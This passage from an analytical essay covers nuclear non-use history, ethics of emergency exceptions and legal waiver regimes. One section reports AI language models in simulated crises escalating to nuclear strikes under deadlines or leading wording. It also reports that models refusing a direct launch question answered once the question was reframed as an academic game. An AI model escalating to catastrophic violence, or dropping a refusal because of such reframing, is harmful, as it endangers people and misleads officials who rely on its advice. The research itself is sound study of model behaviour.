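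On 30 November Truman told reporters that use of the bomb had always been under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to seek assurances. The Joint Chiefs also wanted to keep most of the stockpile for a possible war in Europe. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the Chiefs thought the weapons might bring larger gains later.

Truman kept open the option of using atomic bombs in the Korean War. In April 1951, as communist air forces built up near Korea, he transferred nine complete weapons to the Air Force and sent bombers across the Pacific. The plan was to use them if the enemy launched a major attack from outside Korea, which never came. Later that year, American crews flew practice atomic strikes over Korea and found that they could rarely identify large groups of enemy troops in time.

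President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with nearly three times as many atomic weapons as Truman had in 1950, so scarcity was a weaker reason to hold back. He was also more willing to treat them as ordinary weapons. In March he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. In May his National Security Council accepted that a wider offensive would involve using them on a large scale.

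Eisenhower later wrote that he had let the communist governments know that, without progress in the peace talks, the United States would act "without inhibition in our use of weapons". Nina Tannenwald quotes the passage in *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War* (2007). Eisenhower believed that this threat had brought about the Korean armistice of July 1953, but the timing counts against that. Stalin died in March, and China made its main concession on prisoners of war soon afterwards, weeks before the clearest American warnings in May. Some of those warnings may never have reached Beijing.

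### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

In March 1954, communist Viet Minh forces surrounded more than 10,000 French-led troops at Dien Bien Phu, a valley in northern Vietnam. American officials feared that if the garrison fell, France would give up the war and communism would spread through Southeast Asia. They considered conventional air raids, atomic strikes, ground troops, an intervention with allies, and staying out.

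The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Arthur Radford, favoured air strikes. A Pentagon study group concluded in early April that three small atomic weapons, properly used, could break the siege. The army opposed intervening. Its chief, General Matthew Ridgway, thought air power could not win the war, and the army said in a paper that atomic weapons would not reduce the number of ground troops needed for victory. Both claims could be true, since saving a garrison is much easier than winning a war, but they led officials to very different estimates of what the bomb would achieve.

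The atomic option probably never came up for a decision. On 3 April congressional leaders told Dulles they would support intervention only if allies took part. Britain refused later that month, which ended the plan for any American strike, conventional or atomic. The garrison surrendered on 7 May.

Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister, said that Dulles had offered him two atomic bombs, but Dulles denied it. The best-known evidence that Eisenhower had moral or political objections comes from his biographer Stephen Ambrose, who quotes him as telling an aide, "We can't use those awful things against Asians for the second time". Ambrose cited an interview with Eisenhower as his source, but staff at the Eisenhower library later found that he had greatly exaggerated how much time he had spent with Eisenhower. Eisenhower had also approved plans for extensive atomic strikes on Asian targets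 only a year earlier.

### Why have nuclear weapons stayed unused?

Scholars have offered several explanations for why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Tannenwald argues for a *taboo*, a shared belief that using them is wrong in itself. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), instead calls it a *tradition*, which states keep largely because breaking it would hurt their reputations. Others think fear of retaliation or the weapons' limited military value is enough to explain non-use. Each explanation predicts something different about what leaders and planners said in private.

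| Explanation | What the records should show if it is true |
|---|---|
| Moral taboo | Leaders reject use as wrong, even when it would work and nobody could retaliate |
| Tradition based on reputation | Leaders worry about allies, world opinion and precedent, but would still act if enough were at stake |
| Fear of retaliation | Leaders study the enemy's likely reply, and are readier to act when it can make none |
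| Lack of military use | Planners find few good targets, or find that ordinary weapons would do as well |

Under a tradition of non-use, the damage to a state's reputation from using the capability is part of K in the threshold rule. It raises the threshold, but a large enough threat can still outweigh it. By contrast, a leader who fully accepts a taboo against use never does the calculation.

No leader in the five cases clearly behaved like that. Truman came closest in 1948, but he had ordered the attacks of 1945 and he sent nine bombs across the Pacific in 1951. Eisenhower and Dulles complained about the taboo, which shows that they thought other people held it and that it limited them, but not that they held it themselves. For them it worked much like Paul's tradition, by making the use of nuclear weapons politically damaging. A taboo might also have grown too slowly to determine what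 leaders did so soon after Hiroshima.

Tannenwald's case is stronger for Vietnam. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, and by the start of 1963 the United States had about 2,400 at bases on Guam and Okinawa and in the Philippines and Taiwan. Neither President Johnson nor President Nixon used one. Tannenwald accepts that military doubts and fear of escalation were part of the reason, but argues that they were not enough and that a taboo was critical. But the other explanations are hard to rule out. The JASON scientists found few good targets, and American officials feared a war with China. Two of those officials, Robert McNamara and George Ball, later said they had overestimated this danger. That doesn't weaken fear of retaliation as an explanation, because leaders act on the dangers they believe in at the time.

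Paul's explanation fits Korea best. Emmerson's warning about Asian opinion, Attlee's hurried visit, and Truman's willingness to use the bomb if the war took a sharp turn for the worse are all the kind of evidence it predicts. The explanation also fits Dien Bien Phu if Ambrose's quotation is accurate. In 1945 there was no tradition yet. Marshall and Bard already feared for the country's reputation, but their fears did not change the plan.

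Fear of retaliation explains the gas decision well, and it is consistent with 1945, when the United States attacked an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. It explains American restraint during the early nuclear monopoly less well, unless it includes fear of retaliation by conventional forces. The Soviet Union could not have bombed American cities in 1947, but it could have invaded western Germany.

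Every case of restraint offers support for the explanation that the weapons had little military use. The chiefs of staff doubted the value of gas, the atomic arsenal of 1946 was tiny, and planners in Korea could not find the troops they wanted to hit. Planners disagreed about whether atomic weapons would be useful at Dien Bien Phu. The explanation is weakest for 1953, when Eisenhower's advisers expected atomic weapons to make an offensive in Korea faster and cheaper. The armistice came before they had to decide whether to use them.

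In most of these cases, leaders had several reasons to hold back, and any one of them would have been enough. To tell which reasons mattered, historians would need a case in which the weapon would clearly work, the enemy could not retaliate and a great deal was at stake. The closest case is August 1945, when the United States used the atomic bomb twice. The taboo that some people credit for the restraint since then has never been tested as severely.

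### What the records leave out

In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (2019), Gavin calls this kind of research "writing the history that never happened". He warns that policymakers want lessons from it, while good historians stress uncertainty and context. In a related article, *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), he argues that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain the most important American choices about nuclear weapons.

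Five cases is a small sample, and the cases aren't independent. Truman was president for three of them and Eisenhower for parts of two, and officials in each remembered the one before. The sample is also biased, because historians notice a decision only if someone proposed using the weapon and wrote it down. A taboo strong enough to stop anyone from raising the idea would leave no record, so the best evidence for a taboo would be the hardest to find.

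Many of the participants also had reasons to shape the record. Stimson published his defence of the atomic bombings in 1947 because critics had troubled him. John McCloy, his assistant secretary, recalled urging Truman in June 1945 to offer Japan terms on the emperor and then reveal the bomb, but in another account he only asked, "Why not use the bomb?" In 1985 Nixon said that he had considered using nuclear weapons on four occasions. Within weeks his former adviser Henry Kissinger told the Washington Post that they had never been close to nuclear war. Both statements can be true, since a president can consider using nuclear weapons without coming close to doing so, but Nixon may have wanted to look tough and Kissinger to look prudent. Minutes written at the time are usually more reliable than memoirs, but the minutes of the June 1945 meeting refer to the bomb only as "certain other matters".

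Nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice. Japan might have surrendered within weeks without the bombings, or fought on until an invasion killed far more people. Atomic strikes in Korea might have ended the war early or spread it to Europe. Restraint did not lead to disaster in 1951 or 1954, but that doesn't prove it was the right choice. Similarly, a government that acted on a false alarm wasn't necessarily wrong to act.

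## What do people and AI models choose in simulated crises?

In an invented crisis, researchers can change one detail at a time, such as a leader's reason for holding back, and compare what people choose. Historians can't do this with real crises. Researchers have tried it with members of the public and, less systematically, with officials. Recently they have also put AI models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers.

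### Surveys of the public

Suppose the threat in the running example is certain, so that using the capability has a net gain of 45 units. An ordinary weapon that causes only 5 units of harm is the better choice if its effectiveness is above 0.5. Someone who compares expected harms will switch to the dangerous capability when the weapon's effectiveness falls below that level, but someone who thinks the capability is wrong in itself will refuse it however badly the weapon works. A survey that varies the weapon's effectiveness can therefore help to show whether people are following a taboo or comparing harms.

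In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans this kind of choice. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those weapons had an advantage over conventional ones in destroying an important target. People who still objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That fear is also about consequences, so it belongs in K, the harm that results from use. Among the public, at least, the results fit Paul's tradition of non-use better than Tannenwald's taboo.

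*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested a choice like the one Truman faced in 1945. Earlier polls had asked Americans about nuclear weapons without making them choose between the lives of enemy civilians and American soldiers. This survey went to a representative sample of the US public in July 2015, according to Stanford News (2017). It described a war that began when Iran attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf. The president could send troops to march on Tehran or use a nuclear weapon to make Iran surrender.

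In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said 60% of respondents supported killing 100,000 Iranian civilians with atomic bombs rather than losing 20,000 American soldiers in a ground attack. When the civilian death toll was 2 million, support was still almost 60%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The bomb kills five civilians for each soldier it saves in the first version and a hundred in the second. Support was nearly the same in both, so few people seem to have had a limit between those two ratios. Some may have thought that more civilian deaths were justified because the bomb was also more likely to achieve American war aims. But anyone who approved at both ratios gave very little weight to foreign deaths when estimating K.

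Schwartz (2024) tested a belief found in NSC 68, the 1950 strategy paper, that people in other countries would object to an American nuclear attack more than Americans would. He surveyed people in the United States and India about cases such as a war with Iran or a terrorist group with a deeply buried atomic weapons lab, and randomly varied which country used nuclear weapons. Support was no lower when the attacker was an ally or partner than when it was the respondent's own country. He reported in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% approved even when a foreign country carried out the attack. Leaders who hold back for fear of allied opinion may therefore be overestimating the part of K that comes from allied opposition, though a survey can't show how people would react to photographs of the victims.

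Averages like these are a poor guide to what any one leader would do. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes online experiments, begun in 2019, all using variations of the Iran story. They revealed no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war. Choices depended a lot on context and personal quirks. The research also explored the influence of political identity, gender and the desire to punish.

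The scenarios also leave out most of the politics. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize such surveys for using fictitious stories without real political stakes, and they built their own experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Washington Monthly notes that the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff in the Iran story gave no opinion, but in a real crisis foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a nuclear strike. One of the survey's two designers warned against applying its results to North Korea, which, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons and could retaliate.

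### War games with officials

*The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by the political scientist Reid Pauly, points out that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. People closer to the decision have rehearsed it in war games, in which players act as leaders and the crisis responds to their actions.

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. The players decided not to launch nuclear attacks, partly to avoid retaliation but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would be more effective. Truman's advisers gave much the same reasons during the Korean War.

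The surveys and the games differed both in who took part and in whether the enemy had nuclear weapons, so they don't show that officials are more restrained than the public. Iran had no nuclear weapons in the survey, and neither did any target in Schwartz's, whereas the officials were imagining a war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Members of the public might also have held back if they had faced that risk of retaliation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give officials the Iran scenario or give the public an enemy that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

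Players also have more options than survey respondents, because they can often stall, negotiate or ask what else the military could do. A survey that offers only an invasion or a bomb leaves out most of the options that American officials discussed in 1945. A player may also have to defend a decision to colleagues and then deal with the enemy's next move. This probably makes players more cautious among people who respect caution, but it could make them less cautious in a more aggressive organisation.

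The reasons that players gave may be incomplete. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) studies political-military games at RAND in the 1950s. Many participants had fled or lived through the Second World War, and they did not take nuclear war lightly. As the paper's title suggests, people can make a moral choice without describing it in moral terms. Players who raised military objections may therefore have had moral ones too, and the same is true of the British chiefs who reported on poison gas. Officials who don't remember a world war might play differently from the RAND participants.

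It is hard to draw statistical conclusions from war games because organisers rarely repeat one with the same scenario and starting point. If one group launches and another does not, the cause could be the scenario, the players or a chance remark. Some researchers have tried to address this problem. A report on The Republic of Agora describes a series of games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, designed to study what creates the greatest pressure to use nuclear weapons.

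*Politically unthinkable* argues that nuclear use happens in scenarios, though it has not happened in practice since 1945, because scenario writers neglect the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold. It recommends including the political pressures seen in real crises. If that is right, simulations tend to make K too small and players too ready to launch, although the officials Pauly studied still held back.

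### AI models in a nuclear crisis

Early studies of language models suggested the opposite. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed easily with how the researchers described the situation. Those models are now obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, adds that such studies typically used single decisions or simple games, which can't show how players build a reputation or learn from each other in a long crisis.

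Payne's own simulation used three more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the players led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Neither player saw the other's choice until both had moved.

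The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score, which the models did not see. A return to the starting position scored 0, all-out conventional war scored 100, a limited nuclear strike scored 450 and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Once a model reached the nuclear part of the scale, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would make its action more extreme than it had chosen.

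In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. The table shows how often each model reached that level, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher (450+) | Threat to destroy cities or higher (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

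The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons. On Payne's scale, a threat to destroy cities scores 850 or 950, higher than an actual strike on a military target, so a model that made the threat but never fired would seem to count as having crossed the 450 line. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, but GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and several smaller nuclear strikes in the other.

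No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier for models to learn than surrender, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a side lost ground when it chose a milder action than its opponent. This pattern appeared in the results of earlier turns, which the models had access to, and deaths did not lower either side's score.

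The nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Payne reports in the main text that opponents reduced their level of force after 18% of actions at 450 or above, but an appendix gives 14% (4 of 28 cases). By either figure, a government that expected a limited strike to end a crisis with these opponents would usually have been wrong.

### What changed under a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models and reached 450 on only one of the six sides it played. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached 450 in all of them. The median of its highest score per game was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one.

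Claude's level of escalation barely changed with a deadline, but it won only two of six games against other models, compared with all six without one. In one game it held a commanding lead on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve, so it predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. Axelrod and Iliev had warned against judging an enemy's capabilities by its past attacks.

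The change in GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few games. Excluding the game it played against itself, it reached 450 in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

A bigger problem, which Payne acknowledges, is that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the models read that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that, with national annihilation as the alternative, the leader had to consider all options. The games without deadlines had no such blunt instructions. Models that followed these instructions may have been responding to the wording more than to the deadline.

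The fairest test is a contest over mineral deposits, whose description did not mention nuclear weapons. Whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and won with a limited nuclear strike. Its reasoning was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne says that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the imminent-strike story when nobody enforced the deadline. Those rounds are not among the nine games he lists as having no deadline, which weakens what would otherwise be good evidence that the deadline itself matters.

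Some of this change follows from the threshold rule. A side that is losing with one turn left knows that the harm is coming and gains nothing by waiting, so its option value is zero. But the opponent cannot retaliate after the last turn of a game, so much of K disappears from the model's final decision. In a real crisis, a government that fired at the deadline would still risk retaliation.

### Comparing the three methods

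| | Surveys | War games | AI simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Members of the public, alone | Officials or experts | AI models |
| Does an opponent respond? | No | Usually | Yes in Payne's games |
| Can researchers repeat it with one change? | Yes | Rarely | Yes, cheaply |
| Does a bad choice cost anything? | No | Perhaps some embarrassment | No |

All three methods suggest that people and models judge nuclear weapons largely by what they would achieve. The public was more willing to use them when they worked better than the alternative, and some officials refused because they thought conventional weapons would work better. The models discussed nuclear strikes mostly as a way to gain an advantage, although GPT-5.2 repeatedly tried to limit its strikes to military targets. These results don't rule out moral objections, but they suggest that such objections often give way when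 a strike looks useful enough.

The results differ most clearly on retaliation. The risk of it was one of the main reasons for restraint in Pauly's games, yet Payne's models escalated against opponents that could strike back. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But the models were also playing for territory under rules that rewarded escalation, and the officials in Pauly's games were not. Officials and models would have to play the same game to show how much of the difference comes from the players.

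A later study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), removes the threat of retaliation by giving each of nine models control of the only country with nuclear weapons. If the country launches them, it destroys its rival and wins. Each model reads the same history of nine rounds of rising tension and chooses the tenth move. The researchers vary only the language of the prompt. The subtitle, *Try Asking It in Japanese*, implies that the language affects the answer. If so, the model's choice depends partly on something irrelevant to whether a strike is justified. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

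Wording affects people's choices too, but it can move a model from refusing to answer to choosing a strike. In the language study, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to reply when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear attack. All nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A government can therefore learn little from a model's refusals about what it would recommend in a war game, or from its war-game moves about what it would advise during a real crisis.

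Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects them to help officials assess escalation and choose targets. An official who asks for advice will not describe the crisis as a contest for territory that ends on turn 15. To learn how a model would advise officials, testers would have to ask it for advice in realistic terms, with and without a deadline, and let the enemy respond after the deadline passes.

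## Should a ban have an emergency exception?

If a government objects to a weapon but doubts that it would still object in a crisis, it can accept a ban in advance, as Britain did with the first use of poison gas. It then has to decide whether the ban should hold even in the worst emergency it can imagine. Churchill thought the ban should not hold in such an emergency.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

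The best-known argument for an exception comes from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians, but he makes an exception for what Churchill called a "supreme emergency". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deliberately killing innocent people violates their rights, and neither military advantage nor a saving of lives overall is enough to justify it.
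2. Some defeats, such as those that end in the enslavement or massacre of a whole people, are so terrible that leaders may not ask their people to accept them.
3. Sometimes such a defeat is close, and attacking innocent people offers the only real chance of preventing it.
4. Leaders may then attack them, though in doing so they still commit a crime.

The danger must be both grave and imminent. A country has time to try something else if the danger is distant, and it can survive an ordinary loss, such as that of a province. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, predicted in 1932 that anyone with his back to the wall would use whatever weapon he had, despite any promise. Walzer replies that leaders say their backs are to the wall whenever they are losing, and that the consequences of defeat are what matter.

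Walzer thinks Britain passed both tests from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. France had fallen, German armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany. The bombers could fly effectively only at night, when they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. In November 1940, after a German raid on Coventry, the RAF told its crews simply to aim at city centres.

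Walzer calls this a wager of a certain crime against an immeasurable evil. He declines to put numbers on it, but says the case for bombing grew stronger as a German victory without it looked more certain. He also asks the reader to suppose that bombing cities greatly improved the chance of beating Germany. This is an assumption about effectiveness, e in the threshold rule, and it was disputed at the time. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought bombing could make a third of Germans homeless by 1943, but other scientists sharply attacked his calculations. If the critics were right, Walzer's argument might not have justified the bombing even in 1940, because a grave and imminent danger does not justify a crime that won't avert it.

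The exception also had to end when the emergency did. In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Soviet successes and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The bombing of cities continued until 1945 and killed about 300,000 Germans in all. Walzer believes the great majority of them died after the emergency had passed.

He does not extend the exception to Hiroshima. He thinks Japan never threatened the world as the Nazis did, and that the slaughter American leaders hoped to avoid in 1945 would have come largely from their own demand for unconditional surrender. In his view, they could have avoided an invasion by negotiating, whereas British leaders in 1940 feared what Germany would do if they held back.

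### Who gets to claim the exception?

Walzer would let a government kill thousands of bystanders to save a nation, though he would not let a man kill one bystander to save his own life. He admits he can't fully account for the difference. He says numbers alone don't explain it, because large nations would then have more rights than small ones. His best answer is that people can live in a world with some murders, but a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable.

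A stateless people facing massacre would seem to have the same claim, yet Walzer condemns terrorism by groups without a state. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends him against critics who call this inconsistent, arguing that the exemption is narrow and fits the high value he places on political communities. That explains why communities matter, but not why a community should need a state to qualify.

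Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether the exception should be neutral, so that an enemy could use it too. According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, one of Walzer's conditions is that the state must be a victim of aggression. This would rule out Germany in 1945, even though millions of Germans had good reason to fear the advancing Soviet army. But governments on both sides of a war usually claim to be the victim. If each expects the other to invoke the exception, each has more reason to act first, as in Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

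Frightened leaders may also see a supreme emergency where there is none. Churchill was already using the phrase in 1939, before any major battle in the west, when he argued for mining the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's iron ore. Walzer thinks there was no such emergency then, because Britain still had full confidence in its navy and hoped for a quick victory. The British laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day.

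Walzer recommends distrusting wartime rhetoric and comparing each danger with Nazism. A historian can do this more easily than a cabinet can during a war. Still, people in danger do not always demand extreme measures. In a 1941 poll, about three-quarters of people in rural northern areas that had barely been bombed wanted reprisal raids on Germany, compared with 45% in central London.

Colaner notes that just war theory seems to forbid attacks on civilians in all cases and then permit them in some. Walzer accepts this tension. He thinks leaders can be obliged to do something that remains wrong, and should bear the guilt for it. This view has a practical use, because a leader who admits to a crime can't easily cite it later as a precedent.

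### Absolute bans and thresholds

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they have better results than the alternatives. An absolutist thinks some of these prohibitions hold whatever the consequences. Bellamy writes in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that the theologian Paul Ramsey seems to have treated the immunity of civilians from direct attack as the cornerstone of just war thinking. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, contrasts absolutists with those who would override that immunity only in extreme cases. Walzer and others in the second group hold a form of *threshold deontology*, the view that a prohibition no longer holds when enough is at stake.

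Suppose the 15 units of harm in the running example come from deliberately killing innocent people. The table shows how likely the threat must be before four kinds of decision-maker would use the capability. The first compares expected harms. The second refuses if the threatened harm is below 1,000 units and otherwise compares expected harms. The third always counts the killing of innocent people as ten times worse than other harm, and the fourth is an absolutist.

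| Threatened harm (L) | Compares expected harms | Refuses below 1,000 units | Counts the killing tenfold | Absolutist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 25% | Never | Never | Never |
| 1,000 | Above 2.5% | Above 2.5% | Above 25% | Never |
| 10,000 | Above 0.25% | Above 0.25% | Above 2.5% | Never |

The second column of answers contains an odd jump. If the harm is 999 units, the decision-maker refuses even when the threat is certain, but at 1,000 units a 3% chance is enough. Critics of threshold deontology say that any such line is arbitrary. Walzer's test of imminence helps a little, because it would stop leaders from acting on a 3% chance. Counting the killing tenfold removes the jump, but somebody still has to choose the multiplier. The absolutist avoids these problems but has to accept any catastrophe, however large and certain, that only a forbidden act could prevent.

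### Why forbid even justified exceptions?

A person can believe that some exceptions would be right and still want a rule with none, because frightened leaders will be applying it. Suppose that leaders use the capability in the running example ten times, each time convinced that the threat is real. If they are right four times, they prevent 240 units of harm and cause 150, for a net gain of 90. If they are right only twice, they prevent 120 and still cause 150, for a net loss of 30. The exception does more good than harm only if more than one in four of these emergencies is real. This is the same 25% threshold as before, applied to how often leaders are right rather than how confident they are.

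Nobody has a reliable record of how often claims of supreme emergency have proved true. On Walzer's account, Churchill was wrong to claim one in 1939 and right a year later, but two cases are too few to generalize from. Anyone who drafts an exception can at least check how similar claims turned out.

Using an exception can also weaken the rule for everyone else. If four in ten threats are real, each use gains only 9 units on average, so the exception would do net harm if each use encouraged others to do more than 9 units of harm. Walzer would excuse Britain's bombing policy in 1940, but he calls the bombing the crucial precedent for the firebombing of Tokyo and the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he condemns.

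Vague limits also invite adversaries to test them. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" leaves both sides to work out how much, where and when. In August 2012 President Obama warned Syria against moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. Western governments blamed the Syrian army for several small chemical attacks over the following months, and then for a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 that killed hundreds of people. Obama's loose wording left room to start with small attacks, though it may not have caused the attacks, since Syria's government was fighting for survival.

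A rule without exceptions also protects the officials who enforce it. If a minister can grant a waiver, generals and allies have a reason to press for one.

### When an absolute rule breaks

Baldwin may have been right that desperate governments will break their promises anyway. Members of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines have promised not to use them under any circumstances. They can leave on six months' notice, but not during a war. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which were at peace, gave notice in 2025. Ukraine could not leave because it was fighting a Russian invasion, and it announced that July that it was suspending the treaty, which has no procedure for suspension.

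An older treaty still restricts how Ukraine may lay mines. But the 1997 treaty sets no terms for a member in Ukraine's position, such as a time limit or a duty to report where the mines are. A written exception could have included both. It might also have tempted members in less danger to use mines without leaving the treaty.

Another possibility is to keep the ban but let people who break it argue afterwards that they had no choice. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 1999, when it ruled that the security service had no authority to use physical force in interrogations, but that an interrogator who faced criminal charges might plead necessity. This approach should make people hesitate to break the ban unless they are confident that a court would agree with them, but it works only if they expect to be charged. Israeli prosecutors have hardly ever charged an interrogator, despite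 many hundreds of complaints.

An exception is easier to defend if someone other than the user can quickly check whether the emergency is real and stop the use if it isn't. Checking and stopping are both difficult with nuclear weapons and much easier with a medicine.

### Four written exceptions

Lawmakers, courts and, more recently, AI companies in their safety policies have tried to describe in advance when a rule may be set aside. Four legal examples differ widely in who has to agree to an exception.

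| | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Court opinion on nuclear weapons | Extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | In practice, the state itself | None | None specified |
| US emergency use authorisation | A declared emergency, and a product whose likely benefits outweigh its risks | The health secretary, then the drug regulator | Until the declaration ends or the regulator withdraws permission | Periodic, by the regulator |
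| Pentagon waiver for autonomous weapons | "Urgent military need" | The deputy secretary of defense | No fixed limit | Notice to Congress within 30 days |
| Article 46 of the EU AI Act | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life | A national regulator, though police can start first | A limited period, while normal checks continue | Other EU members and the European Commission can object |

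The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a non-binding advisory opinion, barely makes an exception for emergencies. The judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that they could not decide whether it would be lawful when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". According to the United Nations summary of the case, they split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven opponents thought that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance.

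A nuclear-armed government can read the court's uncertainty as permission, though the court's president warned against this. A threat to a state's survival is also an easier standard to meet than Walzer's, because a state can cease to exist without a massacre, as East Germany did in 1990.

### Emergency use of medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can permit an unapproved medical product, or an unapproved use of an approved one, once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies it. The FDA must reasonably believe that the product may be effective, whereas normal approval requires substantial evidence that it works. The FDA must also reasonably believe that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

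On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, for some patients in hospital with Covid-19. The evidence was thin, and President Trump had been promoting the drug in public. Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that requested the authorisation, later said that officials had pressed him to make the drug widely available. He said he had supported the narrower authorisation as a compromise, to restrict the drug to hospital patients under doctors' supervision. If so, the exception was a concession to political pressure, but it also kept access narrower than the officials wanted.

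The authorisation covered only patients for whom a clinical trial was unavailable or impractical, which helped protect the trials that could show whether the drug worked. In a large British trial reported in early June, 25.7% of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the results ruled out any large benefit. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days, saying that the drug was probably ineffective and posed risks to the heart.

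Under the threshold rule, the threat was certain but e was close to zero, so using the drug was a mistake at any value of p. The review worked because researchers were measuring e during the emergency. The power has no fixed end date, and the declaration that allowed emergency authorisation of Covid drugs remained in place after the public health emergency ended in May 2023.

### Waivers for autonomous weapons

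*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the reissued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a loophole. Unlike the FDA, the Department of Defense grants the exception to itself.

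In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. As Breaking Defense pointed out, either no weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers, and outsiders could not tell which. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and to identify the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration. The Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. The committees can ask questions about a waiver, but this law gives them no power to cancel it.

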